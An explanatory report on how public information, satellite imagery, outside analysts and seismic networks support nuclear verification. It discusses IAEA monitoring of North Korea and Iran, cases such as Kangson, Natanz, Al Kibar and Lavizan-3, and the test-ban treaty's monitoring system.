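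JASON was cautious about paying people for information. The US Rewards for Justice programme had paid more than $125 million for information on terrorism, but its $25 million offer for Osama bin Laden went unpaid. A public reward for pictures of weapons could also make it riskier to carry a camera near a sensitive site. The panel thought it might work better to tell people what to look for and let them report anonymously. It added that chemists and biologists already have professional rules against weapons work, which give them a motive to report it. Rewards can also cause political problems. In November 2026, when Western governments pressed Iran to restore access for inspectors, Iran cited security concerns and an American reward offer for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

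Analysing data that is already public carries less personal risk, and JASON found useful models for it in business and science. In 2000 the Canadian mining company Goldcorp put its geological data online and offered $575,000 in prizes for finding promising places to drill. More than 1,400 geologists from 50 countries took part, and the best proposals greatly increased the mine's yield. Such a contest suits a problem with a clear measure of success, such as writing software that detects new buildings in satellite images. For tasks that need many human eyes, the panel pointed to volunteer astronomy projects, where people classify images because they enjoy it and want to contribute. Most volunteers will find nothing, but experts can use their reports of empty images to rule out places to look.

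JASON concluded that even data that have not been fully validated can be valuable for "cueing", which means directing better instruments or inspectors to a place. It also warned that one false alarm can do lasting damage to confidence in a treaty. The decision to act on uncertain information is ultimately political, and the panel offered no formula for it.

### Keeping records and detecting planted material

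A later standard, the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, sets out how investigators should handle online material so that others can check their work. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office launched it in 2020. They wrote it mainly for investigations of war crimes and human rights abuses, where the evidence may be used in court.

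The protocol's steps for an investigator are searching, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. To preserve a video, for example, the investigator saves the original file with its web address and the time of capture. The investigator also records a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. To verify the video, the investigator checks the person or account that posted it, the technical data in the file and the visible content, such as landmarks and weather. These steps would also suit a treaty body, although the protocol does not bind treaty bodies.

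A hash value can prove that a file has not changed since the investigator saved it, but the file may have been false from the start. A government could publish misleading photographs of its own site, or a rival could plant a document to provoke an inspection. The Open Nuclear Network's paper *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, written for an IAEA safeguards symposium, warns that accidental or deliberate falsehoods could compromise the analysis of open sources, including scientific literature. It proposes first building a better technical understanding of the risk, then having analysts adopt systematic methods that governments and organisations have already developed, along with tools for checking a source's credibility.

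Inspectors' access to sites limits the harm that planted information can do. If someone had forged the Egyptian papers on uranium experiments, inspectors would have lost some time and found no irradiated material to match them. Where inspectors cannot visit, a forgery can mislead the Agency about a country for much longer.

### North Korea since 2009

AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) describes how the IAEA has followed North Korea's nuclear programme without inspectors for 17 years, using satellite imagery and other open sources. In a report of 28 August 2026, the Agency identified a new two-storey building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, as the second uranium enrichment plant there. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026), staff compared satellite images with state media photographs of a June visit by the country's leader,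 Kim Jong Un. The photographs showed centrifuge cascades, groups of linked machines that enrich uranium in stages, on both floors, and the Agency said the building could hold up to 28 of them. Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) notes that the Agency also reported that an expanded annex at Kangson, an enrichment site near Pyongyang, had started operating.

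The satellite images and the interior photographs agree, which is stronger evidence than either would be alone. The images came from outside North Korea and the photographs from its own government, so a mistake in one would not automatically appear in the other. However, the government chose what to photograph. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) cites experts who believe that North Korea wants international recognition as a nuclear state, which gives it a motive to display its capacity and perhaps to exaggerate it. The photographs do not establish how many of the machines work, how long they run each year or how far they enrich the uranium. "Up to 28 cascades" is an estimate of how many fit in the building, and may be a poor guide to how much enriched uranium it produces.

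On 18 November 2026 Director General Grossi told the Board about a further extension, this time to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Construction began in mid-September, and the extension was "externally complete" by late October. Satellite imagery can easily track this kind of construction, but it can't show equipment being installed under a finished roof, and that installation determines when the plant can start.

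The specialist service NK Pro had reported upgrades to the plant in September. *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026) treats Grossi's statement as confirmation of those findings. The statement is useful confirmation that two teams read the outside of the building the same way. But if both teams worked from satellite pictures, their agreement is weak evidence about the inside, for the reason given in the example.

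Reactors are easier to observe remotely because they must release heat, which can produce signs such as steam or warm water outside the building. Grossi reported indications that the five-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, which makes plutonium, "probably" continued to operate and was in its seventh cycle of irradiating fuel. He also said that a light-water reactor there had been running since April, according to HeadTopics' *IAEA reports North Korea expands Yongbyon uranium enrichment plant* (2026). An observer who knows a reactor's power and how long it has run can estimate how much plutonium its fuel contains. Inspectors would have to measure material in the reprocessing plant to determine how much of that plutonium North Korea has separated.

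North Korea may also have enrichment sites that are not publicly known. In 2025 South Korea's unification minister said that the North was running four uranium enrichment facilities every day, according to The Straits Times. The enrichment facilities that Grossi described in November 2026 were at Kangson and Yongbyon. The difference may come from how buildings are counted, or the South Korean government may know of a site that public sources have not identified. The published evidence cannot settle this.

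In a 2018 report quoted by Good Morning America, Grossi's predecessor, Yukiya Amano, acknowledged that without access the Agency's knowledge of the North Korean programme was limited and that "this knowledge is declining" as further activities took place. Commercial satellite imagery has become more plentiful since then, so the Agency may now notice a new building sooner. But it still has no measurements to replace those that inspectors stopped making in 2009, and every year of production adds to the material it has never measured.

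### Iran's bombed sites since June 2025

In Iran the IAEA started with much better information. It estimates that the country had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the Agency's yardstick if Iran enriched it further (weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched). The 440.9-kilogram figure comes from the accounting the Agency kept while it still had inspectors in the country, and satellites could not have supplied it.

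After the withdrawal of June 2025, inspectors resumed only some of their work. By 19 November they had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). They did not get into the bombed ones. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister had signed an agreement in Cairo that set out procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. Iran declared it void on 20 November, after the Board asked that day for reports on the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment of Iran's uranium. The text of the Agency's latest report on Iran, which the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian, describes these events.

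During the winter, analysts could see a great deal of activity at Iranian nuclear sites from above. *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026) documents, with images from January, dump trucks full of soil on the roads to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where construction vehicles were burying one of the entrances. Iran had also replaced the roof of a damaged building above ground. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that a satellite image of 30 January showed a new roof over a building at Natanz that the attacks had destroyed.

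In a report of 27 February 2026, the IAEA described regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. It confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 20% and 60% there. It also reported work at the bombed enrichment plants but did not know its purpose, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). The Agency could not give the current size or location of the enriched uranium stock, or say whether Iran had stopped enriching.

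Even a clear image of the buried entrances may not show why they were buried. Soil over a tunnel can protect it from bombs, obstruct inspectors, or both. The Institute for Science and International Security's earlier *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* gave both explanations for changes to tunnel entrances near Natanz and did not choose between them. A new roof may cover resumed work, or it may only keep rain off the rubble and hide it from satellites. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined a complex that Iran was building inside a granite mountain and cautioned that imagery could not reliably establish its depth or interior layout, Iran International reported. The center still said that the site was not yet capable of enrichment, because construction was continuing and its analysts saw no extra security or equipment unrelated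 to building.

Particle News' *IAEA says most of Iran's highly enriched uranium likely remains at Isfahan* (2026) describes a satellite image from 9 June 2025, four days before the attacks began, of a truck delivering 18 containers into a tunnel at Isfahan. Grossi said in April 2026 that the Agency's "best estimate" was that most of the highly enriched uranium was still at Isfahan, and the Agency believed that the tunnels held about 200 kilograms of it. The estimate is reasonable, but it rests partly on an assumption. Inspectors had established the size of the stock, and the images showed containers going underground. No image shows what the containers held or whether someone has since moved the contents, so the estimate assumes that they held the uranium and that it is still there. Inspectors could test this by checking the seals and measuring the uranium, but they have had no access to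 the seals since the war.

A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further attacks on nuclear facilities, and the IAEA's access shrank again. In the three months before the Board's quarterly meeting in November 2026, the IAEA inspected only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to readmit inspectors to the damaged sites, citing Grossi's view that nothing technical prevented such visits.

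The Agency's report of 13 November also described a plant that it had never inspected. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the Agency as saying that it still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believed that the plant was in the tunnel network, which satellites had photographed many times. The Agency knew that the plant existed because Iran had declared it, but 17 months of imagery had not shown where in Isfahan it was.

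As of late November 2026, the IAEA could not verify Iran's current uranium stock or enrichment activities, or confirm that Iran had not diverted material. Tabnak correctly pointed out that this does not prove Iran has diverted anything to a weapon. But the lack of any public image of uranium leaving Isfahan gives little assurance that it is still there, because a few containers could leave in an ordinary truck, between satellite passes or under cover.

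### How far public information can replace inspection

What public information can prove depends on what the agreement limits. JASON expected frequent satellite images to offer new ways to count and locate missile launchers and other large objects. If an agreement limited only such objects, or banned construction at named places, inspectors could use public imagery for much of the routine checking. They would still have to account for decoys, objects under roofs, and objects that a state moves between satellite passes.

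Nuclear safeguards limit what a state does with material, and public information can replace only a small part of the inspection this requires. IAEA guidelines call for verifying highly enriched uranium every month, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Inspectors do this by weighing containers, measuring enrichment and checking seals. Hourly photographs of the building would not replace any of these checks. In North Korea and Iran, remote observation has worked well for detecting new buildings, reasonably well for reactors, and poorly for enrichment plants, which need little space and can operate underground.

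Remote observation also becomes less informative the longer it continues without inspections. Analysts can interpret a truck at an Isfahan tunnel because inspectors once recorded what Iran possessed and where it was. As months pass, Iran could have done more without being seen, so that record becomes a less reliable guide to the present. If inspectors return to Isfahan, archived images can help them decide which entrances to open first and which movements to ask about. They would then have to measure the uranium they find and compare it with the 440.9 kilograms in the last estimate.

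## What the Middlebury Institute and other outside analysts have contributed

A handful of research groups produce most of the published analysis of hidden nuclear sites. One is the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which belongs to Middlebury, a private college in Vermont, but has its main office in Monterey, California. William Potter founded it in 1989, and foundations and governments fund it through grants and contracts. Its staff study satellite images, videos and trade records. They also teach, and they brief diplomats in Vienna through VCDNP, a non-proliferation center which the James Martin Center runs there.

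Journalists are another large audience. Jeffrey Lewis, the center's best-known imagery analyst, gave well over 35 interviews after the attacks on Iran in June 2025, according to Middlebury's Caitlin Fillmore. His team's assessment of the damage contradicted some of the Trump administration's statements.

The Institute for Science and International Security is the Washington group that published the Natanz images in 2002. David Albright, a physicist, founded it in 1993, and it has drawn on foundation grants and US government money. It writes technical reports, mostly on Iran and North Korea, and briefs officials and reporters. Officials also talk to the Institute, and some of its reports combine image analysis with information from unnamed sources. Readers cannot always tell which findings come from the images and which from the sources.

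Open Nuclear Network is newer and based in Vienna. One Earth Future, a private American foundation, set it up to reduce the risk of nuclear war by giving governments on different sides of a crisis the same public information. The network's analysts have concentrated on North-East Asia.

People move between these organisations. Melissa Hanham, who worked at the Middlebury center, became Open Nuclear Network's deputy director. The network's director, Laura Rockwood, had been a senior lawyer at the IAEA and then head of the VCDNP.

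### Middlebury's closure in Monterey

On 27 August 2025 Middlebury's trustees voted to end the in-person degree programmes of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the graduate school in Monterey that grew up alongside the center. In *Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*, President Ian Baucom attributed the decision to a steep fall in applications since the pandemic and several years of large deficits in the programmes. According to the institute, Middlebury decided in April 2026 to close the last online master's programmes in August 2027.

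The center will continue, with offices in Monterey, Washington, Vermont and Vienna, because Middlebury chose to keep the centers that pay for themselves. But it will lose the graduate school that trained some of its analysts. It can recruit elsewhere and still runs its own programmes, but it will no longer have the school's language students nearby. If a large funder withdraws, it presumably cannot expect the college to make up the difference.

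The field is small. Albright's institute and Lewis or his colleagues each had a part in three of the five cases below. They have also checked one another's claims and those of other groups, so losing one organisation would mean fewer findings and fewer people able to point out mistaken ones.

### The search for Kangson

In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. The plant was far more advanced than he had expected. Lewis and others suspected that North Korea had built an earlier plant elsewhere, but they did not know where to look.

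In 2018, leaks gave them a place to start. A South Korean newspaper reported that US officials had located a secret plant. In May the Washington Post, citing Albright, reported an underground site "believed to be called Kangsong", and at the end of June the Post and NK Pro published the name that US intelligence used, Kangson. Grace Liu, a recent Monterey graduate on Lewis's team, told Middlebury's Eva Gudbergsdottir that none of the places called Kangsong on the center's map fitted. The spelling without the final "g" led them to Chollima, a steel town outside Pyongyang that had been called Kangson under Japanese rule.

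Chollima is full of large industrial buildings. *North Korea's New Old Enrichment Site* (Lewis, Stein and LaFoy, 2018) describes how the team narrowed them down. Lewis and his colleague Dave Schmerler began with the town's steelworks and tile factory, because state television had filmed the country's leaders visiting both. They went through every video they could find and geolocated each scene by matching details such as walls, roofs and roads to a spot on a satellite image. They ruled out each building they could match to a scene, work that Lewis called exhausting.

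One large facility was left, a walled compound that did not appear in any film of a leader's visit. The method has an obvious weakness, since an ordinary factory that no leader had toured would also have stayed on the list. The team therefore bought high-resolution images and looked for other signs. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) describes what it found:

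- a main hall 50 metres wide and 110 metres long, inside a perimeter wall about a kilometre long;
- apartment blocks of up to seven storeys, unlike the simple houses nearby;
- a monument and a mural of the kind North Korea puts up after a leader's visit;
- an image from April 2002 of the hall under construction, on land that had been fields in 2001;
- eight winter images from 2017 and 2018 in which snow covered the neighbouring roofs but not the hall's, so something inside was giving off heat.

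Any busy military factory could have most of these features. Lewis told The Diplomat that "we can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant", though he had found no obvious inconsistency. The magazine nevertheless presented the site as an enrichment plant, relying on a US government source who confirmed that it was the compound American intelligence called Kangson.

The US government thus supplied both the name that prompted the search and the later confirmation. The team worked out the location itself and established when construction began. Readers depended on American intelligence for the claim about enrichment. It had noticed the construction in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010.

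Other specialists were unconvinced. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) found "little tangible evidence" for enrichment. Its *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argued that the site lacked the infrastructure that enrichment usually needs and looked more like a factory for centrifuge parts. A person familiar with US intelligence still thought that Kangson was enriching uranium but called the evidence inconclusive, according to Business Recorder's *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says*.

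The IAEA gave its own reasons in *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022). Kangson shared infrastructure characteristics with the Yongbyon plant, and it was older, which fitted the Agency's chronology of the enrichment programme. The Agency added that without access it could not confirm what any North Korean facility was for. Its 2024 report of the same title described a new annex along Kangson's main building. North Korea had started the annex in February 2024 and enclosed it by early April.

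In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges. The Middlebury center's open-source team and NK Pro compared them with satellite images and concluded that he was probably at Kangson (*North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant*, NK Pro, 2024). In 2025, according to The Korea Herald, Director General Grossi also placed the photographs there and referred to "an undeclared enrichment facility at the Kangson Complex". The Agency has since reported that the annex is operating, and according to Reuters it apparently started up in January 2026.

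The location published in 2018 has held up, but evidence of the building's purpose took six more years to emerge and came largely from North Korea itself. The plant's capacity is still uncertain. The Diplomat calculated from the floor area that Kangson could produce about 20% more than Yongbyon, but an American intelligence source told the magazine that it produced twice as much. A later study by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, estimated that the hall probably held 3,936 centrifuges in 24 cascades, though nobody outside North Korea can count them.

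It is unknown whether the Middlebury finding influenced the IAEA. In its reports, the Agency credits no outside group with finding Kangson, and the United States may have told it about the site years earlier. Either way, the Agency had no inspectors in the country and could do little except watch. The IAEA later used Kangson as a comparison, assessing that a new building at Yongbyon resembled the Kangson plant, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*.

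### Natanz, 2002–2003

Lewis's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), on Arms Control Wonk, disputes the many accounts that credit an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), with exposing Natanz. It quotes the trade journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported in December 2002 that the United States had given the IAEA the coordinates of Natanz and a second site, Arak, about six months earlier. The NCRI's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) gives the date of the group's own announcement. The primary document is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report to the Board of Governors on the Agency's dealings with Iran. Together with Albright and Hinderstein's report on the images, *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2002), these sources give the following order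 of events.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About June 2002 | The United States gives the IAEA the coordinates, and Agency staff study commercial images of both sites | Hibbs, quoted by Arms Control Wonk |
| 14 August 2002 | The exile group names both sites at a press conference in Washington | National Council of Resistance of Iran |
| September 2002 | The Director General asks Iran's vice president about the press reports, and they agree on a visit | IAEA |
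| October 2002 | The date first set for the visit passes | IAEA |
| 12 December 2002 | The Institute publishes commercial images and identifies a probable centrifuge plant | Albright and Hinderstein |
| 21–22 February 2003 | The Director General visits Natanz, which Iran declares to the Agency for the first time | IAEA |

The satellite images in the December report cannot have caused the IAEA's decision to visit, because Iran had agreed to a visit three months earlier. The Institute for Science and International Security (2002) noted that the Agency was already trying to get access to the sites. The Institute had bought the images after reading the exile group's claims. Albright told Reuters that he was publishing because he wanted the IAEA to inspect the sites, according to Islamweb's *Iran Rejects U.S. Nuclear Weapons Charges*. The images may have made it harder for Iran to postpone the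 visit again, but the documents do not show that they did.

The exile group's announcement has a stronger claim to credit. In September the Director General asked Iran to confirm what the media had reported in August, so the announcement at least gave him a public reason to raise the matter. If Hibbs was right, the Agency already had the coordinates and needed only an occasion to ask. It might have asked anyway, perhaps later. Lewis also believes that someone leaked the American information to the exiles. The timeline shows who knew first, which is consistent with a leak, but it doesn't show how the exiles found out.

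One clearer effect of publication was that Washington could talk about Natanz without revealing its own imagery. On 14 August, a US State Department spokesman refused to comment on the exile group's claims because they involved intelligence. On 13 December, the day after the Institute's report, another spokesman discussed both sites in detail and said what each could produce. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran* reports both statements. Senior officials also told CNN (2002), which illustrated its story with the commercial photographs, that they were convinced Iran was building large nuclear facilities.

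The 2003 report also contains a better documented example of public information leading to access. During the February visit, Agency officials asked Iran about open-source information on possible enrichment at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. Iran admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but denied using nuclear material there. It refused a visit, then opened part of the workshop in March and all of it in May. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

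The breaches that the IAEA listed in June 2003 concerned uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 without declaring it, and the places where it had stored and processed that uranium. They did not include the construction of Natanz, which Iran had not yet been obliged to report. The Agency learned about the import from the supplier country after repeated enquiries. The publicity about Natanz drew attention to Iran, but the evidence of a violation came from a government's trade records and from inspectors.

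### Al Kibar, 2007–2011

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, at a site usually called Al Kibar or Dair Alzour. In mid-October, after press reports that the target had been nuclear, the IAEA said it had no information about an undeclared facility and was in contact with Syria. On 24 October Albright and his colleague Paul Brannan published commercial images of a tall, square building beside the river and suggested that this building was the target. Its outline resembled that of the reactor at Yongbyon. Images released within days showed that Syria had cleared the site.

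The Institute was the first to show the public where the building had stood, though Israel and the United States already knew. In April 2008 US officials released photographs from inside the building and gave the IAEA their information. Director General Mohamed ElBaradei complained that they should have shared it before the bombing, when inspectors could still have examined the building. Inspectors visited in June and found particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria said the building had been a non-nuclear military site, blamed Israeli munitions for the particles, and did not let the inspectors return.

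In May 2011 the IAEA Director General concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In 2022 the IAEA again said the building was "very likely" a reactor, and it still treated North Korea's help with the construction as an allegation.

The inspection came eight months after the Institute's images but only two months after the American disclosure, so the images probably did not cause it. Outside monitoring also failed in this case. A commercial satellite had photographed the building in September 2003, four years before the attack, but no outside analyst is known to have noticed it. Kangson was similarly on Google Earth for years before anyone publicly asked what it was. In both cases, analysts began to search only after someone else had told them there was something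 to find.

### Lavizan-3, 2015

In February 2015, while Iran was negotiating with six world powers over limits on its nuclear programme, the National Council of Resistance of Iran claimed to have found another secret site. It said Iran was enriching uranium with advanced centrifuges in underground halls in Tehran, at a place it called Lavizan-3. Its evidence included a photograph of a heavy door, supposedly lined with lead to stop radiation.

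Lewis and his colleagues at Middlebury investigated, and he published the results in *Foreign Policy* in March. The photograph of the door had come from an Iranian company's website, where it advertised a product. The suspected enrichment site belonged to Matiran, a firm that makes identity cards and other secure documents, which would explain the guards and walls. An enrichment plant also has little use for a lead door, because uranium gives off little penetrating radiation.

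These objections discredited the photograph and gave an ordinary explanation for the security, but they could not prove that there was nothing underground. Still, the exiles' earlier success at Natanz was a poor reason to believe them here, particularly if their information in 2002 had come from someone else.

The IAEA has not published any finding about Lavizan-3, and there is no public sign that it asked for a visit. Its staff may have reached the same view as Lewis independently, or may never have taken the claim seriously. Whatever the Agency did, the rebuttal was useful to reporters and legislators, who were hearing the allegation during a negotiation and had no inspectors to ask.

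### Geo4NonPro

The Middlebury center also tried to get more people to examine such images. Hanham devised Geo4NonPro, a website where anyone who registered could view satellite images of suspected weapons sites and comment on them. Gudbergsdottir explains that the center hoped to attract people with knowledge its own analysts lacked, such as shipbuilders and geologists. The center relaunched the site in 2018 and posted the Kangson images there.

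The Kangson team had already chosen and studied the compound before the images went up, so the volunteers could interpret the images but did not discover the site. The detailed public criticism came from specialists writing for 38 North. There is no publicly documented case of the IAEA acting on a comment from Geo4NonPro.

Geo4NonPro's design may explain part of this. Its open questions lacked the clear measure of success that JASON looked for in a contest. An answer to "What is this hall for?", for example, can't be confirmed until an inspector goes inside. A geologist might still recognise a tunnel-boring machine or a type of rock in a spoil heap, but it may take a long time for the right specialist to register. Geo4NonPro is better evidence that an open platform can publish images and invite scrutiny than that a crowd can find secret plants.

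### How published work reaches inspectors

The IAEA routinely collects news and articles, so published work can reach it without any effort by the author. The most valuable part of an article is often a set of coordinates, because the Agency can use them to order its own images instead of relying on the author's interpretation. It has paid for all such images of North Korea with extra contributions from member states.

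The Agency sometimes names an outside author. For several facts about Yongbyon, its 2022 report cites the account that Hecker published after his visit in 2010, including what North Korean officials told his group about making uranium gas and reactor fuel. The visitors also learned that the plant held about 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades. Because Hecker had been inside the building, his account included details that satellite images could not show. The Agency still called the plant the "reported" centrifuge facility and looked for independent signs of operation, such as working cooling units, which it observed from early 2012.

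A member state can also bring a published finding to the Agency or quote it at a Board meeting. This helps a government that has learned something from its own satellites or agents and does not want to reveal how. The American statements of December 2002 worked in much the same way, although US officials made them to the press. But if the government was also the researchers' source, its citing the finding does not corroborate it.

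Analysts also have direct, though less visible, contact with the Agency. They meet its staff at conferences, and Open Nuclear Network wrote its paper on misinformation for an IAEA symposium. Gastelum and Feldman's *The International Safeguards Working Group on Open Source and Geospatial Information* describes a group that the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a professional association, formed in 2012. In 2018 the group organised a special issue of the association's journal, with nine technical papers and an introduction from the IAEA. These channels mostly carry methods, such as software that recognises nuclear equipment in photographs, and seldom an allegation against a particular state.

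Training and recruitment may matter more over time than any single article. Yana Feldman of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a co-chair of the working group, lectured students in 2016 about working as an open-source analyst at the IAEA. Monterey graduates have also gone on to work at the Agency, bringing the center's methods with them. Middlebury's decision affects training and recruitment most directly. The center can go on publishing after 2027, but fewer young analysts will have spent two years learning alongside its researchers.

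### What confidentiality hides

Because State Evaluations are confidential, outsiders trying to judge whether a publication influenced the IAEA can usually only compare dates. If an article prompts the IAEA to question a state and the state answers satisfactorily, the public may never learn of it. The known cases are mostly large disputes that reached the Board, so they probably leave out many smaller effects of public information.

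Published documents can also be incomplete. The IAEA's 2003 report on Iran traces the Director General's question about Natanz to the press and does not mention any American briefing. If Hibbs was right about the briefing, the report gives the reason the Agency could state openly and omits information the Agency already had. A report that credits open sources may therefore overstate their role, and the Kangson reports, which do not mention outside groups, may understate it.

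Only people who worked on the files could settle such questions, and they are bound by confidentiality. Outside groups' own claims of influence need the same caution. The Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities* states that the Institute first revealed Kangson publicly in May 2018. The Institute did publish the name then, with a slightly different spelling, but Middlebury's team found the site two months later. We can't tell from either fact when the IAEA first put Kangson on its own list.

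## Independent monitoring of the nuclear test ban

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth that instruments can record hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists outside government can therefore measure the event itself and compare it with records of past explosions and earthquakes. An enrichment plant produces few signs that can be detected beyond its fence, so the analysts who found Kangson had to rely on indirect evidence such as roofs, walls and melted snow.

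The test-ban treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, for weapons or civil purposes. After Tonga joined in July 2026, it had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). All 44 states listed in an annex must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. The ninth state is Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

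Until those nine ratify, the treaty's Executive Council does not exist and nobody can order an inspection. The monitoring network can operate before then. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in 2026 that Russia still runs the 32 facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna.

### The International Monitoring System

The complete system will have 321 monitoring stations, which use four technologies, and 16 laboratories. Of these 337 facilities, 307 had passed certification by February 2026, according to CTBTO (2026).

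| Technology | Stations planned | What the instruments record | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Vibrations of the ground | Underground explosions |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans | Underwater explosions |
| Infrasound | 60 | Pressure waves in the air, too low to hear | Explosions in the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, xenon gas | Showing that an explosion was nuclear |

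Waves in rock, water or air can show that something exploded, but a large chemical blast produces them too. Only radioactive debris proves that an explosion was nuclear. After an underground test, most of the debris stays in the rock, but xenon, an unreactive gas, may seep out over days or weeks. Xenon-133, the isotope that stations look for most often, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so this evidence soon fades.

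The first task is to pick a signal out of the constant background of small tremors. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the CTBTO's International Data Centre does this. Software compares the average strength of the recording over a short window with the average over a much longer one, and registers an arrival when the ratio passes a set threshold. It makes this comparison through many frequency filters, because a weak signal may stand out in only some bands.

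Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over a few hundred metres to more than 40 kilometres. Adding the sensors' recordings together averages out random noise, so 16 sensors can detect waves up to four times weaker than one sensor could. In practice the gain is somewhat smaller.

The centre's software then searches for a single source that would explain the arrivals at several stations, and publishes a provisional list of events. Analysts correct this list, discard false events and add missed ones. About 60% of the events in their final bulletin come from the automatic list.

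A seismic station can estimate its distance from an earthquake or explosion by timing the arrival of two kinds of wave. Compressional waves, called P-waves, push and pull the rock along their path. They travel faster than shear waves, called S-waves, which move the rock from side to side. If P-waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and S-waves at 4.5, they take 90 and 160 seconds to arrive from a source 720 kilometres away, so a gap of 70 seconds puts the source about 720 kilometres away. An array can also estimate the direction. Several stations on different sides of the source can locate it much more accurately.

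Seismic waves travel faster through some regions than others, which makes it harder to locate an event. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, describe an international effort that began in 1999 to calibrate the network's location estimates, with specialists from about twenty countries meeting every year for five years. An error of 50 kilometres can determine whether an event appears to have happened under a test site or under the sea.

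To tell an explosion from an earthquake, analysts first look at the event's location and depth. An event 10 kilometres down is almost certainly natural, since no state has ever placed a bomb near that depth. They then compare the event's P-waves with its S-waves. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so its P-waves are stronger relative to its S-waves than those of an earthquake, which is a slip along a fault. For larger events they also measure surface waves, which are weaker for an explosion than for an earthquake with P-waves of the same size. In small events the surface waves are usually lost in the noise, and analysts have to rely on the ratio of P-waves to S-waves at whichever stations recorded them.

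### Who can see the data

The network's recordings and bulletins go to the 188 states that have signed the treaty. Each state may run a national data centre and analyse the recordings with its own methods. The public has no general access, but researchers can apply to use the data for scientific work, and tsunami warning centres receive some of the data directly.

Outside seismologists have other sources of data, including the Global Seismographic Network. The US Geological Survey and American universities run its roughly 150 stations with partners abroad and put the recordings online for anyone. Many national networks do the same, and some of these open stations also belong to the treaty's auxiliary network. Seismologists can therefore often study an event within hours, using records that no single government controls.

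NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation that specialises in detecting nuclear tests, belongs partly to the official system. Frode Ringdal, its director from 1977 to 1997, was scientific secretary of the Group of Scientific Experts, the international body that worked out how a monitoring network could function, for twenty years. NORSAR is also Norway's national data centre. It can judge a suspicious event independently of the accuser and the accused, but it shares instruments and methods with the treaty organisation.

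### From a suspicion to an inspection

The treaty supplements the monitoring system with voluntary confidence-building measures, such as reporting mining blasts of 300 tonnes or more. A state can ask another to explain a suspicious event and can expect an answer within 48 hours, with on-site inspection as the last resort.

Negotiators argued over the rule that a request for an on-site inspection must rest on data from the monitoring system, national technical means or both. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some states wanted to exclude national technical means because they feared that the few countries with spy satellites and large sensor networks would use them selectively. The United States insisted on their inclusion. The compromise accepts such data if the state obtained them in a manner consistent with international law.

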